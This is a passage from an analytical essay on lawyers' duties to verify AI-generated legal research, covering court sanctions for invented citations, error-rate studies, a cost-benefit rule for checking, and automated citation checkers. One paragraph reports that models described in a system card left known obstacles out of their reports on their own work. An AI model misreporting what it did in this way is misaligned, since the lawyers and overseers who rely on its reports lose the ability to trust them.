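Whether the results extend to other professions depends partly on what people in those professions can check. The orthopaedic doctors and the Spanish family doctors were not allowed to look anything up, so they could check the AI's advice only against their own knowledge. Lawyers can look up a citation, but the doctors in Qazi's study could also use conventional references, and they still missed many of the planted errors.

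## The duty to verify, mapped onto appropriate reliance

Lawyers have more explicit duties to check AI output than most professionals do, and courts have described these duties in detail when criticising lawyers who broke them. That makes legal practice a good test of Williams's claim that duties of review and verification reduce to appropriate reliance. The claim fits the ABA's guidance on AI tools fairly well but fits the court rulings less well, because judges expect lawyers to read the cases they cite, however reliable the tool, and to be honest about what went wrong.

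### What lawyers have to do

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives guidance on generative AI. As Williams summarises it, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", if necessary by drawing on other people's expertise, and should check its output. How much they should check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing of the tool has given them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

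Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a paper in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a ruling other courts often cite, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit addressed what that inquiry must include. A lawyer named Lee was appealing the dismissal of a medical malpractice suit and had trouble finding a case that supported her argument. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case*, she asked ChatGPT, which suggested a case that did not exist, and she cited it without reading it. The court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, because otherwise they cannot confirm that the cases exist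 or that arguments based on them are tenable. It referred Lee to its grievance panel and saw no need for a special rule on AI, since lawyers already had to ensure that their submissions were accurate.

New York's state courts took a similar view in 22 NYCRR Part 161, which came into force on June 1, 2026. Under the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it, because their duties are the same whatever tools they use. Some legislators disagree. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* discusses a bill that would require an affidavit disclosing any use of generative AI in drafting.

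Part 161 also contains a model rule, which applies only in courts that adopt it. Under the rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a court paper, including a litigant without a lawyer, should understand the tool's capabilities and limitations. They must also review the paper carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material.

The better a lawyer's experience with a tool, the less checking the ABA's standard requires. *Park v. Kim* sets a minimum level of checking for court filings, with no exception for tools that have a good record.

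### Three duties and three concepts

Williams pairs the duties with concepts from human-factors research:

| Duty | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | Calibration | A lawyer's confidence in a chatbot's citations matches how often they are real |
| Check in proportion to the tool and the task | Functional specificity | She checks the chatbot's citations more closely than its grammar |
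| Review before filing | The decision to rely | She keeps the output that is right and removes what is wrong |

In Williams's account, these together make up appropriate reliance, which researchers can measure by how often a lawyer accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. Williams considers the second rate more critical.

Lee and See define calibration in terms of trust. Williams uses confidence instead, partly because the law regulates conduct and not attitudes. But confidence isn't conduct either, and a lawyer whose confidence is well calibrated can still behave badly. Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, told the court that vLex "does not have good citation capabilities". Judge Failla found that he either knew that using AI as he did would produce faulty citations or was aware of a high probability that it would.

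This awareness counted against Feldman. To impose sanctions on her own initiative, Failla had to find that he had acted in bad faith, and a judge can infer bad faith when someone suspects a problem and deliberately avoids confirming it. A lawyer who sincerely believed that AI tools never invent cases would have been worse calibrated than Feldman, but bad faith would have been harder to show, at least until the first warning. That lawyer would probably have breached a different duty, the ABA's requirement to understand the tool.

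That duty also differs from calibration because it requires only a *reasonable* understanding. A lawyer who studies the best available tests of a tool may meet the duty but still be badly calibrated if the vendor has since changed the model. Correctly guessing the tool's error rate would make the lawyer well calibrated, but would do nothing to meet the duty.

The second pairing, between proportionate checking and functional specificity, leaves out the stakes because functional specificity covers only how a tool's reliability varies. Williams notes that the acceptable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory research memo and a filed brief. If the same tool finds the citations for both, the lawyer should be equally confident in them, but she should check the brief more carefully because a mistake there would do more harm.

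The minimum in *Park v. Kim* also limits how much a lawyer can reduce her checking when a tool is reliable. If a research tool had supplied 10,000 citations in tests without inventing one, she would have reason, on the ABA's sliding scale, to spend less time checking that cases exist. She would still have to read every case she cites in a federal court brief, which is sensible because a real case may not support her argument.

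Judge Arun Subramanian asked for a similarly broad check in *Hill v. Foundation Media* (September 2026). He told lead lawyers who use AI to confirm that someone has double-checked every citation, quotation and legal proposition, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026).

### Correct citations that nobody has read

The third pairing treats review before filing as a decision to accept or reject the AI's output. Here, the case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance leads to a different conclusion from that of the courts.

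Feldman's first brief does badly on both counts. If all 60 citations came from his tools, including the eight misquoted cases, then 22 had known errors and 38 did not. He filed them all, so he would have accepted 100% of the correct output and caught 0% of the incorrect output.

Now suppose his tools had made no mistakes and he had filed the same number of cases without reading them. He would again have accepted 100% of the correct output, and his rate of catching errors would be undefined because there were none to catch. By the case-by-case definition, he would have relied appropriately all 60 times, but he would have breached Rule 11 as the Second Circuit reads it.

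A court is unlikely to learn of such a breach, because judges and opponents usually don't ask how a lawyer prepared a brief until they find a false citation. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on outcomes, even though the duty concerns conduct.

Errors in a filing can also be evidence that the lawyer did not check it. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, New York lawyer Tricia Lindsay filed two briefs with invented citations. She swore that she normally checks case names, docket numbers and citations by hand against legal databases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein concluded that she obviously had not done so for these briefs, because a manual check would have instantly exposed any of the invented citations. He ordered her to pay $2,500, according to *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

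An invented case is strong evidence that nobody looked it up properly, but people can also cite real cases without checking them. Leaving out a relevant case is weaker evidence of carelessness, since a diligent search can miss one.

Williams's mapping would work better with the evidential definition, which is based on the evidence available at the time. The ABA's "reasonable basis" and Rule 11's reasonable inquiry are both close to that standard.

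But the evidential definition doesn't fully capture the duty either. With the tool that invented none of 10,000 citations, a lawyer would have excellent evidence that the next case exists, and perhaps, after further tests, that it supports her argument. She would still have to read the case, because *Park v. Kim* requires that however strong her other evidence is.

### What a signature certifies

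New York's model rule puts more weight on outcomes than Rule 11 does. Under the model rule, a person who signs a paper certifies both that she has reviewed it carefully and that it contains no fabricated or fictitious content. If a lawyer looks up 60 citations but misreads one search result and leaves in an invented case, the second certification is false even though she reviewed the paper carefully. The judge may then choose whether to sanction her.

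The promise about content is also narrow, because a lawyer can truthfully sign a brief that omits the controlling case but contains nothing invented. The omission may still breach her duty of competence, which Williams argues she cannot meet just by reviewing the AI's output.

A signature also doesn't prove that a lawyer saw the paper they are responsible for. In litigation involving the company LiveVideo, a brief with a lawyer's typed signature contained a leftover line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Magistrate Judge Barbara Moses found that the lawyer had let other people use his electronic filing credentials to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, Moses recommended sanctions for this and for the suit's improper purpose, and treated the signs of AI drafting as evidence that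 he had abandoned his duties.

Lawyers can also be responsible for AI errors when other people did the research. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers for six months and fined each $2,500 over briefs that cited nonexistent cases and misrepresented real ones. Duane Morris reports that unlicensed law graduates had prepared legal arguments and gathered authorities, and that the lawyers admitted they did not usually verify the citations. In most reliance experiments, the person who sees the AI's advice also makes the decision. The two lawyers relied on their staff's work, so measuring how well the staff handled AI output would not show that the lawyers failed to check that work.

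### Verification without AI

In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in March 2026, a lawyer breached the duty to verify, though she may not have used AI. Her brief for Danuta Dec, a Polish immigrant, cited two nonexistent cases and included a fake quotation. The errors were in the section on the standard of review, which concerns how closely an appeals court examines the decision being appealed.

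The judges thought the errors looked like AI hallucinations, but the lawyer said she was "way too technologically challenged" to use AI. She wrote that she had presumably copied the passage from an older brief, though she could not find it. The judges considered her denial plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported a standard that nobody disputed. They admonished her publicly but imposed no other sanction, and they reminded lawyers that they can submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check its citations.

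On her account, she never decided to accept or reject an AI's output, so a measure of reliance on AI would have nothing to count. Extending the construct to cover reliance on old briefs, colleagues and any other source would fit the law better, because the duty to verify applies to all of them. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) the Sixth Circuit based the obligation to verify citations on competence and candour "no matter the tools attorneys use".

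As with the chatbot's memo, the score would also depend on whether legal propositions or citations are being scored. The Dec brief apparently stated the legal standard correctly but cited invented authorities for it, so the passage would be correct if scored by proposition but partly wrong if scored by citation.

A lawyer named Blackburn relied on a similar distinction in *Dixon v. Cartagena* (July 2026). He argued that every case he cited was real and supported his point, and that the 17 quotations that did not match the originals were fair paraphrases. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Willis rejected this defence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026). Even if the paraphrases were accurate, he had presented words written by himself or a machine as quotations from a court.

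Blackburn also accused his opponents of 40 faulty quotations, apparently relying on an automated checking tool. The tool had searched the wrong case for at least one of them. The quotation came from an earlier decision, and the opponents had mentioned the case the tool searched only because it later overruled part of that decision. The court then checked the opponents' quotations and citations itself. The tool's results needed checking, as did Feldman's three rounds of AI review.

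### Candour

Rule 3.3 of New York's professional conduct rules prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or failing to correct one she made earlier. The duty to correct continues after she has relied on an AI tool's output in a filing.

Two days after Feldman filed his brief, Joel MacMull, the co-defendant's lawyer, emailed him a list of its errors and asked him to withdraw it. Feldman later falsely wrote that he had already notified the court, which first heard of the problem from MacMull. In her ruling, Failla objected to Feldman's knowing use of flawed research methods, his refusal to verify his filings and his unwillingness to "come clean". A measure of appropriate reliance might reflect the first two objections, but not his unwillingness to come clean.

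What lawyers did after someone noticed the errors seems to have mattered a good deal:

| Case | False material | Lawyer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Park v. Kim* | An invented case | Said that ChatGPT had suggested it | Referral to the grievance panel |
| *Flycatcher* | 14 invented cases and eight false quotations, then errors in two more filings | Gave inconsistent explanations | Default judgment against the client, and fees |
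| *Jimenez-Fogarty* | Invented citations in two briefs | Described checks that the judge found she had not made | $2,500 |
| *Dec v. Mullin* | Two invented cases and a false quotation | Apologised and accepted responsibility | Public admonishment |

Feldman also made many more errors than Dec's lawyer, and four cases from different courts cannot isolate the effect of candour. But the Seventh Circuit cited the apology in deciding against further sanctions, and Failla wrote that a significant reason for the default judgment was that Feldman kept filing false citations after she had warned him. The Seventh Circuit did sanction a lawyer for AI-generated errors in another immigration appeal, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, according to Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026).

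### Other duties, and other people's errors

Confidentiality concerns what a lawyer puts into a tool, whereas appropriate reliance concerns what she does with the output. If she pastes a client's secrets into a public chatbot, she may breach her duty to the client even if the answer is perfect and she checks every word. Williams analyses only competence and verification, not confidentiality, fees or advertising.

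The construct also treats under-reliance as a failure, though the duties generally permit it. A lawyer who rejects a correct AI draft and does the research by hand has under-relied. But Williams includes doing without the tool among the options for a lawyer who finds its output too costly to verify. The lawyer can also turn down the task, use the tool only for parts she can check, verify everything at full cost, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk, which may expose her to liability. Under-reliance could later become a professional failing, since a New York State Bar Association task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI.

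Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers for missing errors in their opponents' briefs. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the judges were troubled by the false citations and, to a lesser extent, by the government's lawyers' failure to catch them. The court did not create a formal duty to audit the other side's work, according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

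Reporting an opponent's fabricated citations can affect whether a lawyer recovers fees, even when there is no formal duty to report them. The ABA Journal reports that a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not reported them. MacMull did report Feldman's, and Failla awarded him most of the $43,086.59 he asked for. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to point out such errors, according to the National Law Review. She cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman had limited means. The opponents in both cases had to judge a brief that somebody else had written, perhaps with AI, and a measure of how well the brief's author relied on a tool leaves out that judgment.

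### England and the count of cases

The English High Court described a similar duty in June 2025, when it dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, much as they are responsible for a trainee's work. It covers advice to clients as well as arguments in court, so it is broader than Rule 11, which applies only to court papers.

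Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions involving AI hallucinations. One English entry is *R (Munir)*, a November 2025 immigration case in which the Upper Tribunal found one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

The database had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). By October 10, 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Many of the people involved are not lawyers. The database listed 239 American cases of AI hallucinations involving lawyers when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) consulted it in February.

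The growth shows that warnings and sanctions have not stopped the problem, but the count is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI over the same period. The database includes only errors that came to a court's attention, so a lawyer who files 60 unread citations that all turn out to be real will not appear in it.

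## How much checking is enough

The ABA tells lawyers that how much they should check AI output depends on the tool and the task, but it doesn't explain how to decide the amount. A simple approach is to compare the time and effort a check takes with the harm it is likely to prevent.

### A rule for checking

A check is worth doing if

$$c < p \times d \times h$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the check, $p$ is the chance that the output contains an error, $d$ is the chance that the check finds it, and $h$ is the harm that finding it avoids.

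Suppose 2% of a chatbot's citations are invented, and a three-minute search exposes 95% of those. If an invented case in a filed brief does as much harm as losing 100 hours of a lawyer's time, each search avoids an expected loss of 1.9 hours (0.02 × 0.95 × 100), so she should look up every citation. If she is only making notes for herself, an invented case might waste half an hour. Each search would then save her about 34 seconds on average, so she can leave it until she decides to use the case.

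In a brief with 40 such citations, the chance that at least one is invented is 55% ($1 - 0.98^{40}$). If she spends two hours looking them all up, each has only a 0.1% chance of being an invented one she missed, and the chance that the brief contains at least one falls to about 4% ($1 - 0.999^{40}$).

Looking up only half of them is a poor compromise. The first 20 searches lower the chance of an invented case from 55% to 35%, and the next 20 lower it from 35% to 4%. The second half achieves more because a single invented case can be enough for a sanction, so clearing part of a brief does limited good while the rest may still contain one. (These figures assume that errors are independent. If a tool's inventions cluster in briefs on obscure subjects, fewer briefs will contain one, but the bad briefs will contain several.)

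The harm in the formula should include harm to clients, opponents and courts. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, a 2026 paper on how checking declines as AI spreads, argues that lawyers still check AI drafts because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. But a lawyer who counts only her own penalties will check too little if she expects nobody to notice.

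For a very reliable tool, the rule can recommend less checking than *Park v. Kim* requires. If a tool invented none of 10,000 citations in testing, its true rate of invented citations is very probably below 0.03%, so a three-minute search would avoid an expected loss of less than two minutes.

### Error rates, old and new

A lawyer needs an error rate to use the rule, and the rates lawyers quote most often are out of date. Williams cites rates for chatbots and legal research tools from studies by Dahl and Magesh and their colleagues, but those products have changed a good deal since the studies were done.

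Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, ran a newer test on eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. They reconstructed 92 requests for legal documents from real filings that contained AI-generated errors, and gave each request to every model. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

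| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 93% |

The last column again assumes independent errors. The rates count only nonexistent cases and citations that belong to a different case from the one named, so a real case that the model misquoted or misdescribed counts as correct. On the other hand, requests based on filings that went wrong may be harder than average, which could raise the rates. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times since the test, but the rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is a good reason not to assume a newer model needs less checking. The newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

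AI models can differ widely on tests of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects that include law, without letting them search for answers. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explains that it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. In April, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions (0.86 × 43). The hallucination rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

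By September the rate for OpenAI's best model had fallen to 51%, from 92% for an earlier one, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 86% of the other 40 incorrectly and declines the rest, so it gives about 34 wrong answers, or 36% of its definite answers. The second answers only 36% of the other 40 incorrectly, so it gives about 14 wrong answers, or 19% of its definite answers. A lawyer who switched from the second model to the first without checking more would be nearly twice as likely to rely on a wrong answer, although the gap may be smaller in legal tools that search a database before answering.

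A model can also get a question right once and wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions. Compounding could account for much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right about 89% of the time. A lawyer who tries a tool on one task and likes the result has seen something closer to the single-try score than the consistency score.

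Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, so the test is more informative about reading photographs and diagrams than about legal citations. It may be more relevant to lawyers who give a model scanned evidence. Williams warns that results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record.

### What reading the output cannot find

The rule works well for invented citations because a search is cheap and usually finds them. It works badly for errors of omission.

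Suppose a tool does in minutes the research that would take a lawyer ten hours by hand. There is a 5% chance that it has missed the controlling case, and the harm from missing it would equal 200 hours of her time. She could spend an hour reading the output carefully or redo the research.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the omission | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the output | 1 hour | 5% | 0.5 hours |
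| Redo the research | 10 hours | 90% | 9 hours |

Neither check is worth the time it takes, so under the rule she should do neither and accept an expected loss of ten hours. If the harm were twice as great, redoing the research would be worthwhile, but it would take the ten hours that the tool was supposed to save. Two searches would still be more accurate than one. If the tool misses the case 5% of the time and she misses it 10% of the time, independently, both will miss it only 0.5% of the time. The New York City Bar Association's advice to supplement AI research with human research, which Williams cites, makes sense on that basis, but following it means giving up the time saved by the tool.

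Quicker checks against other sources can help. If an hour with a good treatise would reveal half of such omissions, it would avoid an expected five hours of harm. The harder problem is that the lawyer doesn't know the omission rate is 5%. Anyone can estimate how many of a tool's citations are false by looking them up, but to estimate how often it misses a controlling case, somebody has to find the controlling cases independently.

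Tools that carry out long tasks on their own may also fail to report what went wrong. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. If a research tool could not open a database and did not mention it, the lawyer would see a normal-looking memo and have no particular reason to search that database herself.

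### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, doubts that AI saves lawyers much time once they check it properly. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI reproduces patterns in its training data and has no built-in connection to the facts, so any output may be false.
2. Users can't see how the AI reached an output, so they can't judge its reliability from its reasoning.
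3. Lawyers have duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead courts, so they must verify whatever they use.
4. They must do this manually, and the more efficient the AI makes them, the greater the need for verification.
5. The net value of AI is the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification.

Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of using AI will often be negligible. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he applies this conclusion to research, drafting and document review, and calls it a hypothesis.

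The first three premises support a duty to check, but they don't show that checking takes nearly as much time as the AI saves. The second also matters less than it may seem, since a lawyer can look up a case without knowing how a model found it. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, but a faster tool does not by itself make a citation slower to verify. Lawyers would spend more time checking overall if they used the time saved to file more, or if the tool cited more cases, as Liu and colleagues found newer models do. Yuvaraj also argues that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more. That could justify more checking of important work, but there is no obvious reason why the extra time should match the time saved.

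Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* supports Yuvaraj with an example. An AI tool does research that would have taken a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours or more (about 19 minutes per case). But a lawyer who did the research by hand would have to read those cases too. If reading takes eight of the original ten hours, the tool can save at most two. If searching and rejecting irrelevant cases takes seven hours and reading the useful ones takes three, it could save up to seven.

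Whether the paradox holds therefore depends partly on how lawyers spend their time. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that Yuvaraj has no time measurements. Its own evidence is not much better, and firms may not have the numbers either. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

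The practitioner also argues that lawyers already check the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting with a blank page. This is plausible for a routine letter, where an experienced lawyer can quickly see what is wrong. One reader of the article objected that confirming that a case doesn't exist can take a long time, which isn't a problem with textbooks, and that checking also means finding what the AI left out.

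How long it takes to identify an invented case depends on the lawyer's database. If a search of Westlaw finds nothing, the case is probably invented. A failed search of a free database is weaker evidence, because many real cases are missing from it. Feldman, who had given up his subscriptions, would have needed more time to check a case than a lawyer at a large firm using the same chatbot.

Slaw also says that many litigators never read the cases they cite, even without AI. If so, verification may look like new work partly because those lawyers were skipping work they already owed the court. Lawyers make mistakes without AI too, so a fair test would count the mistakes left in AI research and in ordinary research after a lawyer has checked each.

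The paradox is most convincing when checking means redoing the work, as with a search for every relevant authority, and least convincing when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. A lawyer might search for hours for a decision on an unusual contract clause, but if a chatbot suggests one, she can find out in 20 minutes whether it is real and contains what she needs.

### Automatic checks

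According to Above the Law, Yuvaraj expects little help from automated checking because the checking systems may have the same flaws as the AI they check. *Closing the Loop* (2026), an article on legal AI, is more optimistic. It proposes that a language model suggest answers and a separate system, following fixed rules, reject any it cannot verify. Mathematicians can already work this way because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. The article acknowledges that legal questions are less suitable because they often have competing interpretations. But checking whether a case exists requires only a complete database, so Yuvaraj's objection has little force there.

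Liu and colleagues tested how well AI systems check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, to avoid text written by AI, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The five kinds of error were invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated content. The AI checkers could search CourtListener and the web.

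GPT-5, working step by step with search tools, found the largest share of the errors (the highest *recall*). Claude Code, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, had the largest share of warnings that were right (the highest *precision*).

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| For every 100 errors: found | 84 | 63 |
| For every 100 errors: missed | 16 | 37 |
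| For every 100 errors: false alarms | 122 | 20 |

GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated content, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not fully fix this. Missing cases also caused false alarms. Of 132 genuine citations not found in CourtListener, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker Google model, flagged 66%.

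About a quarter of the citations in the full data set contained errors. Errors should be rarer in an ordinary brief, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. If the checkers raised false alarms at the same rates per genuine citation as in the data set, GPT-5 would raise roughly 16 false alarms in the 40-citation brief and Claude Code two or three. The brief would contain less than one invented case on average.

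A lawyer should still look up all 40 citations, not only the ones GPT-5 flags. Checking only the flagged ones would save her over an hour, but if GPT-5 missed 16% of invented cases, the chance of leaving one in the brief would be at least 12%, compared with 4% if she looked up all 40. If leaving one in did 100 hours of harm, the extra risk would amount to about eight hours on average, which is more than the time she would save.

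Automatic checking makes more sense as an addition to her own search. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had left in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names and wrong volume numbers.

The test may be too easy in some respects. Liu and colleagues invented citations to series of law reports that do not exist, which a model might recognise as fake without searching. Chatbots usually invent cases in real series. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, while one of the briefs the researchers collected had over 1,000. Even with these short excerpts, in an analysis of three kinds of error, 37% of GPT-5's misses occurred because it reached its limit of 30 steps before verifying the citation.

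Newer models will probably check citations better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. They would still need access to the right records, and the benchmark does not measure whether they can find a controlling case that a brief omits.

### Procedures in place of error rates

Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how severe its failures are and how likely somebody is to catch them. These are the three quantities on the right-hand side of the checking rule. New York's courts and bar associations repeatedly ask for evidence about them but, in Williams's account, substitute procedures for that evidence, including AI policies, training, tool approval and signed certificates of review.

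These procedures can look more informative than they are. For example, when the New York courts' technology division approves a tool for judges and staff, it confirms that the product is technologically safe, but not that it is suitable for any particular task. Under other guidance, legal aid organisations should establish their own error rates, but they have few resources for it, and a small trial provides little evidence. If an organisation tries a tool on 20 documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could still easily be 10%, since a tool with that rate would process 20 documents without an error about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the organisation would need about 150 documents without an error.

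Williams's main example of a failed procedure is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which lawyers on both sides filed invented citations. The facts are in the June 2026 *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. The city's lead lawyer, a partner in a Texas firm, filed four invented citations from an AI research tool. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, and most of the professional courses she had taken in 2025 covered AI. Judge Sharion Aycock also found that the lawyer knew the tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

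The opposing lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had no AI policy and had not taken a course on the subject, so Aycock ordered her to take one. Williams mentions the policy and the training order without making clear that they concerned different lawyers. The difference matters because the lawyer with training had made the same mistake as the one without it. Wilson also repeated the mistake after the hearing, filing more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case two months after she apologised to Aycock.

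Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the briefs, but neither had checked the citations. One had let the city's lead lawyer sign for him on filings he had not read. Aycock fined all four lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them for discipline.

Williams thinks the firm's policy failed because it told lawyers to verify without saying how much verification the tool and task required. Many policies have this gap, but it doesn't explain this case. The lawyer verified nothing, and even a rough guess at the error rate would have justified looking up the citations. *Withers* is better evidence that policies and training don't make people check than that lawyers fail to check because they lack data on error rates.

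The city's lawyer also pointed out that her legal arguments were correct even though the cases were not real. Aycock considered this irrelevant, and quoted another court's description of such an outcome as "a stroke of pure luck". She explained that under Rule 11, courts judge whether a lawyer acted reasonably when signing. The checking rule likewise depends on the chance of an error, not on whether one turned up.

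Williams contrasts all this with *technology-assisted review*, in which software predicts which documents in a large collection are relevant to a lawsuit, since each side may have to hand those over. To test the software, lawyers can label a random sample themselves. If the sample contains 100 relevant documents and the software found 80 of them, its recall is about 80%. Courts have accepted this kind of evidence for over a decade.

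According to Williams, the method works because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. Missing 5% of the relevant documents may therefore be acceptable. An AI-drafted brief meets none of these conditions. It is a new piece of writing, reviewing it may take as long as writing it, and one invented case can be a serious failure even if the other 39 are real.

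Williams goes too far, though, in writing that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of false citations by sampling documents from each model, and Williams also calls for error rates by task. Such a rate cannot show that a particular brief is accurate, but a lawyer can use it to decide how much checking the brief needs.

Researchers could estimate rates of omission in a similar way. They could collect legal questions for which experts agree on the controlling case, put them to a tool, and count how often it misses that case. The experts would have to research each question by hand, but only once, and many lawyers could use the result. Researchers would have to repeat the test as tools changed and update the answers whenever a court overruled a case. Vendors might pay for some of this, but Williams notes that they have a strong incentive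 to promote their tools even when evidence is scarce, so lawyers would have reason to prefer figures from somebody else.

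## The duty of independent judgment

Verifying an AI tool's output and exercising independent judgment about it are separate duties, and a professional can do one without the other. A lawyer can look up all 40 citations in an AI-drafted brief, confirm that every case exists and supports its point, and file the brief without considering whether she should make that argument at all or whether her client would do better to settle. A judge might think hard about an AI summary of a week's testimony and reach a decision she can defend in detail, but never check the summary against the testimony and so not know that it leaves out a witness.

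Verification means checking a tool's output against something other than the tool's own output, while independent judgment means reaching or endorsing a conclusion for reasons the professional has personally weighed. The requirements of the duty of independent judgment depend on what "independent" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three senses of independence

A radiologist has a *prior view* if she reads a scan and records her finding before opening the software's report. A judge who starts from a draft opinion still has her *own reasons* if she tests the draft against the record and could justify the result without it. A doctor makes *separate errors* if she is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong than when it is right.

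A professional can have her own reasons, a prior view, or errors independent of the AI's without having all three. In the Spanish primary-care simulation, doctors who couldn't see the AI's suggestions still made the same mistake as the AI in 40% of the consultations where it was wrong. They had a prior view, and presumably reasons for it, but their errors often matched the AI's. The judge with the draft has her own reasons but no prior view. Someone who decides by tossing a coin makes errors independent of the AI's but has no reasons for the decision.

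Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people whose first answer was right keep it despite wrong advice. Experimenters ensure that people have a prior view by making them answer before they see the advice, and RSR measures only whether they keep that view. It can't detect whether they have their own reasons for it, since a doctor who is merely stubborn can have a perfect score.

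RSR is also a poor measure of how separate a person's errors are from the tool's. In the earlier X-ray example, the doctor at first misread 25 of 100 X-rays and the tool misread 15, with five in common. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about four (0.25 × 0.15 × 100). After seeing the advice, she misread only 16, but the tool had also misread eight of those, compared with about two if their errors had been unrelated. The advice made her more accurate but her errors much less separate from the tool's. RSR reflects the three shared errors that she picked up from the tool but leaves out the five that both made from the start.

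### What the rules ask for

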